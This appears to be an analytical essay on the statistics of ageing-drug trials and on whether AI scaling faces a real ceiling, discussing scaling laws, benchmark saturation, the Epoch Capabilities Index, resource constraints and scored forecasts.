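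Partial cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. Biologists can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which resembles the cells of an early embryo. In partial reprogramming they stop early, hoping to make the cell younger while it remains, say, a skin or nerve cell. The method has lengthened the remaining lives of old animals. If the process goes too far, cells lose their identity and may form tumours. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a cancer cell biologist, doubts that anyone could stop the process at the right point throughout a body whose parts depend so closely on one another.

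In 2024 Mair described reprogramming as a high-risk project that might one day slow or reverse the ageing of cells, but did not know whether it would work in people. An early human trial in one organ can show whether the treatment is safe and whether that organ works better, but not whether the whole person ages more slowly. Drugs designed with software, such as rentosertib and zasocitinib, treat single diseases, so even if they succeeded completely, the risk of death would still keep doubling with age.

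### What a ten-year trial could detect

Suppose that a drug halves the rate at which death risk rises, and that researchers give it to 5,000 people and a placebo to another 5,000. The Gompertz curve for American men predicts these deaths:

| Age at start | Length of trial | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | Difference | Typical difference from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 years | 125 | 112 | 13 | 15 |
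| 50 | 10 years | 310 | 247 | 63 | 23 |
| 70 | 10 years | 1,479 | 1,211 | 268 | 44 |

Five years into a trial, the effect of a drug that slowed ageing more than anything in the history of medicine would look like chance. After ten years, it would be fairly clear in the 50-year-olds and obvious in the 70-year-olds. Detecting an effect a tenth as large would take far more people or far more time. Even the clear result would show only that ageing had slowed over those ten years, and a claim about living to 150 would still depend on extrapolation.

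Researchers would like to measure biological age instead of counting deaths. An "ageing clock" estimates how old a body seems from signs that change with age, such as substances in the blood. But *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* notes that biological age has no precise, generally accepted definition. A clock could also mislead researchers if its reading improved but the risk of death did not, as happened with irregular heartbeats in the trial of heart drugs. Amodei therefore asks for markers that stay reliable when people try to improve them, and guesses that these may be the most important thing missing.

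Ageing clocks can already help researchers choose which of many compounds or doses to study further. Before using a clock instead of deaths to prove that a treatment lengthens life, researchers would need several large trials in which treatments that lowered the clock's estimate of age also reduced deaths by the expected amount. No treatment is yet known to slow human ageing, so researchers have nothing to calibrate a clock against.

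### Complexity, time or a missing target

Complexity may well explain why people age as they do. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* derives the exponential rise in death risk from parts of the body that depend on one another, so that damage in one spreads to others. Lanier was troubled by the same kind of complexity in the joined heart and lung. A remedy need not be equally complex, since one gene made a large difference in a worm, which also has many interacting parts. *Hacking Aging* adds that no natural law requires death risk to rise as it does in humans, and that in some species the risk stays flat for long periods.

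The most immediate constraint is that researchers do not know which change in the human body would slow ageing, and have no trusted short-term measure of whether they have made it. Complexity makes that change hard to find, though AI could plausibly shorten the search. AI can do least about the time needed for trials. If researchers found the right drug in 2027 and began a trial at once, the number of deaths would show fairly clearly around 2037 whether it worked. Testing whether it lets anyone live to 150 would take 90 years in volunteers who started at 60.

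## Telling a real ceiling from a slowdown in AI scaling

A limit on scaling, the practice of improving models with more computing and data, can be hard to spot even though AI developers get new measurements with every model they release. Until quite late, a performance curve that will level off looks almost the same as one that won't, and a curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to a limit.

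### An exponential and an S-curve

Suppose two quantities start at 10. The first doubles every year without limit. The second grows almost as fast at first but can never pass 1,000, because its growth rate is the first quantity's rate multiplied by (1 − x/1,000), where x is the second quantity's current value.

| Value | S-curve's growth rate compared with the exponential's | How much later the S-curve gets there |
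|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% lower | Both start here |
| 100 | 10% lower | 7 weeks |
| 500 | 50% lower | 1 year |
| 900 | 90% lower | 3.3 years |

Someone whose measurements are accurate to within 10 per cent could not tell the two curves apart until the value reached about 100. Even then, they would struggle to tell whether the cap was 1,000 or 2,000. Early data reveal very little about the height of a cap, so a convincing estimate has to come from other evidence, such as the number of chips that factories can make.

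Tests cap scores at 100 per cent, so a model's gains can shrink even while it keeps improving at a steady rate. Suppose its odds of solving a typical problem triple every year. Starting from even odds, its score rises from 50 per cent to 75, 90, 96 and 99, and the yearly gain falls from 25 points to about 2. Faulty problems, like those in SWE-bench Verified, lower the cap below 100 per cent.

### What scaling laws predict

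Researchers can avoid this cap by measuring how well a language model predicts text. The usual measure is loss, the average of −ln *p* that Centaur's developers also used, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or part of a word that came next. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the computing C that goes into training:

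loss ∝ 1/C^0.05

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much computing (2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰). This figure is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also derived an exponent of 0.054 from their other equations, which lowers the figure to about 380,000.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" did not expect its formulas to hold forever. Its equation for computing eventually predicted a lower loss than its equation for data allowed, so one of the two had to fail. The paper put the crossing at very roughly 10²⁴ operations but warned that this figure depended heavily on the exact exponents. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times as many operations.

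Developers got past that point partly by changing how they divided computing power between model size and training data. For 100 times as much computing power, Kaplan's equations give a model about 26 times as large and only four times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in a study known as Chinchilla after its main model, recommended increasing both about tenfold. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to Kaplan using small models and not counting all of their weights. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the difference to uncounted computing in the last layer and to training settings. The measured slope of a scaling law can therefore reflect the experimenters' choices as well as the nature of learning. *From Approximation to Emergence*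 (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

The other main revision added a floor:

loss = floor + A/C^α

Loss has a floor above zero, because writers have real choices and nobody can predict every next word. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies find an exponent of about 0.05 if they leave this floor out. At that exponent, halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing. When the floor is included, the exponent is larger and applies only to the loss above the floor. Hoffmann's published fit implies an exponent of about 0.15, and a later refit by Epoch AI's researchers implies about 0.18. On those figures, halving the loss above the floor takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much computing.

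Both formulas can fit the same data for a long time. Suppose the loss is 2.6 and the floor is 1.8. Fifty times as much computing would lower the loss to about 2.2 with the floor and about 2.1 without it. Another fiftyfold increase would lower it to 2.0 with the floor, but the formula without one would give a loss below 1.8, which is impossible if the floor is real. The floor's position is also uncertain. Hoffmann's team estimated it at 1.69, and the refit of the same experiments gave 1.82.

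### Ord's reading and the optimists' reply

Toby Ord, whose model of agents' failure rates appeared earlier, argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws are evidence of very poor returns. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had halved the error with a million times the computing, that another halving would take a million times more, and that the one after that would probably be "game over". In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he extended the argument to every way of scaling up computing, including letting a model think for longer. The gains are steady, but they require exponential growth in inputs, which cannot continue forever.

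His arithmetic is right for the formula without a floor. But loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, because it averages over every word, and most words are easy to guess or don't matter. Suppose that one word in a thousand is the answer to a hard calculation, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct answer from 10 to 90 per cent. This would lower an average loss of 2 by only about 0.002, or a tenth of one per cent. A small change in loss can therefore come with a large change in ability or with no useful change at all, so the useful tasks need their own measurements.

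Optimists also reply that computing has been growing exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that training computing grows fourfold a year, and at that rate it increases a millionfold in ten years. If better algorithms also triple the effect of each unit of computing every year, the combined effect increases a millionfold in less than six years.

Falling prices strengthen this reply. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. Ord found this unimpressive, since a person would solve one for less than $5. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was scoring 98 per cent at $0.52 per puzzle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Developers may have prepared their models for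 this kind of puzzle, so the fall of more than 8,000-fold is probably not typical. Still, it shows that the cost of the first success is a poor guide to later costs.

Ord is still right that exponential growth in inputs must end. If algorithms stop improving at the same time, progress on his measure would slow severely.

### Tests that were supposed to last

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned. When the first set appeared in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems on which the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI.

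Those two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that had affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 2025 score would have been about 9 per cent of the sound problems instead of 5 per cent of them all. The correction therefore explains very little of the rise.

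The ARC Prize Foundation makes the ARC-AGI tests, looking for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. When the foundation released the test in March 2025, the best public AI systems scored below 10 per cent. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 per cent.

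ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best score from a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same day.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember between moves. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one used context-management features that OpenAI designed. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, points out that preserving a model's reasoning between steps may reflect how people use it. But OpenAI's launch chart compared the 99.9 per cent score with older models' results under less favourable conditions. The fair comparison is between 30 and 62.7 per cent,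 still a very large gain in six weeks.

AI systems can improve by working faster as well as by scoring higher. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. A chart of the scores alone would leave out the time saved, which is much of the improvement.

These results show that current methods can pass these tests, and they are evidence against a general ceiling near the level of 2025. But the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and a system can pass a test without having the ability that people hoped it measured. Developers see which tests attract attention and can train for similar tasks.

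Successor tests cover some of what remains. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a formal language that a computer can check. Because the problems were unsolved, the test doesn't rely on an answer key that could be wrong. At the easy end, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced 544 elementary questions to test whether models answer them correctly every time. Google says leading models have improved greatly on these too over the past six months.

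### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because most tests are useful for only one to three years, Epoch AI combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows the approach from school examinations, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, using the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

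Here *a* sets how sharply scores on a test rise with ability. The formula produces the flattening described above, so a model can keep gaining points on the index after its score on an old test has stopped rising. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
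| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way improved by only 6 points a year. This looks like Kurzweil's succession of S-curves. But companies had moved much of their effort to reasoning models, so the slower figure may not show how far the older kind of model could have gone. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, but warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

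In the summer of 2026, someone could easily have mistaken noise for a ceiling. Claude Fable 5 set a record on 9 June, and nothing beat it for 12 weeks. At a rate of 14 points a year, the record should have risen by about 3 points in that time. But the 90 per cent interval for Fable 5's score alone ran from 159 to 166, so the pause was very weak evidence of a ceiling. Astra then beat the record by more than 4 points.

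As with chess ratings, steady linear gains on this index can correspond to exponential growth on another scale. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

The index also misses whatever its component tests miss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch's researchers call the method an early attempt. In November 2026 they tried six models on real tasks from their office. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard they expect of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index. Epoch had changed the index's statistical method earlier that month, so scores from before and after the change do not belong on one curve unless Epoch recalculates both.

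### Chips, power, data and money

Physical limits are easier to judge because they set a cap that doesn't depend on the shape of a progress curve. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Constraint | Largest training run, in operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
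|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that scale by then if it kept growing fourfold a year. Power would be the first limit on growth, followed by the supply of chips.

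Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

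Events have mostly stayed within Epoch's ranges so far. In its chip model, Epoch assumed that factories would make 30 to 100 per cent more AI chips each year and that each new chip would be 44 per cent faster. Together, these imply that new computing power would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the actual rate since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year. The largest operating data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, drew about 946 megawatts in September 2026. It would have to grow about sixfold in four years to supply the 2030 training run by itself, though a company could divide the work among several sites.

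The gap between the two growth rates matters more. If the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest training run grows fourfold, the run's share of the supply rises by 60 per cent a year. A run that took 5 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2026 would need about a third of it in 2030. Longer runs can postpone the problem, but no run can use more than the whole supply, so growth must eventually fall towards the rate at which factories add capacity. That would be a slowdown rather than a ceiling, since at 2.5-fold a year Ord's millionfold increase would take 15 years instead of ten.

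Money imposes a similar limit. Epoch reports that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Four more years of this growth would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, a sixth of what all the world's workers earn. Investors might pay for part of that if AI replaced enough labour, but this pace almost certainly cannot last until 2030.

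Data is the least certain constraint. Epoch estimated that the public web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. Larger models need proportionally more data, so 30 times as much text would support a model 30 times larger, trained with about 900 times as much computing. Images and video might roughly triple the supply. AI systems can also generate training data, which works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch left AI-generated data out of its estimate because the evidence was mixed.

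Based on these constraints, *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that natural text will run out towards the end of the decade and that the computing power used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that took six years would then take 20 to 25. The paper allows that the slowdown could be avoided if training models to reason creates new, general abilities instead of drawing out ones they already had.

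Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again judged that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It named investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely reasons for a change. The curve would also flatten if investors lost confidence, governments intervened or chips ran out, so anyone who sees a plateau needs to check the inputs before concluding that the method has reached its limit.

### Scoring forecasts from both sides

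A forecast can be scored fairly only if its wording, measure and deadline are fixed before the result is known. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* is a good example. It specifies the publisher, a deadline of 31 December 2026 and what happens if Epoch revises its method. In March 2026 traders gave the most likely range, 170 to 175, a 29 per cent chance and anything below 165 about 17 per cent. Extending the trend from that month's best model gives about 170.

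The Brier score grades such probabilities by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance that a test will remain unbeaten by AI until a certain date scores 0.81 if AI beats it sooner. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance that AI will automate a job by a certain date also scores 0.81 if it doesn't. The score therefore penalises wrong forecasts of AI's limits and of its progress equally, provided someone records both.

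| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Tao, 2024: the hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | Failed warning. Even the later and harder Tier 4 fell within two years. |
| Superforecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance that AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts: 8.6% | Failed warning. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. |
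| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Failed promise. The share at his own company was just over 80% in May 2026. |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Failed promise. The best score that August was about 75%. |
| Epoch AI, 2024: fourfold growth in training computing is feasible until 2030 | Open. Chip supply is within the forecast range, but spending growth looks unsustainable. |

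The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists alongside superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions. In spring 2026 its panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' forecasts therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (80 per cent times one half), so their unconditional median would be later.

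The AI Futures Project expected much faster change in its *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and far exceeds human abilities by the end of that year. In early 2026, the group graded the scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. It had pushed its forecast dates back in December 2025, and it moved them earlier again in April 2026.

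Much of the gap between the two groups comes from their definitions. The institute's standard requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Automating programming is far narrower, so it could happen in 2028 even if AI doesn't meet the institute's standard until 2050.

How inaccurate *AI 2027* appears also depends on the choice of measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on internal jobs of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long. But the forecast was about tidier tasks like METR's, so it should be judged on those. METR's current tasks are too short to show whether it was right.

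So far, the institute's forecasters have predicted slower progress than occurred, and the AI Futures Project has predicted faster. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a few near-term misses are weak evidence about 2050, because a forecaster can be wrong about mathematics tests and right about how long it takes to automate nursing administration or law. Both groups could give probabilities for the same results at the end of 2027, such as the highest score on the Epoch index and the share of Epoch's office tasks that a model completes to an employee's standard. The index would show whether models were still improving at the rate of the past two years, and the office tasks would show how much of that improvement carried over to paid work.
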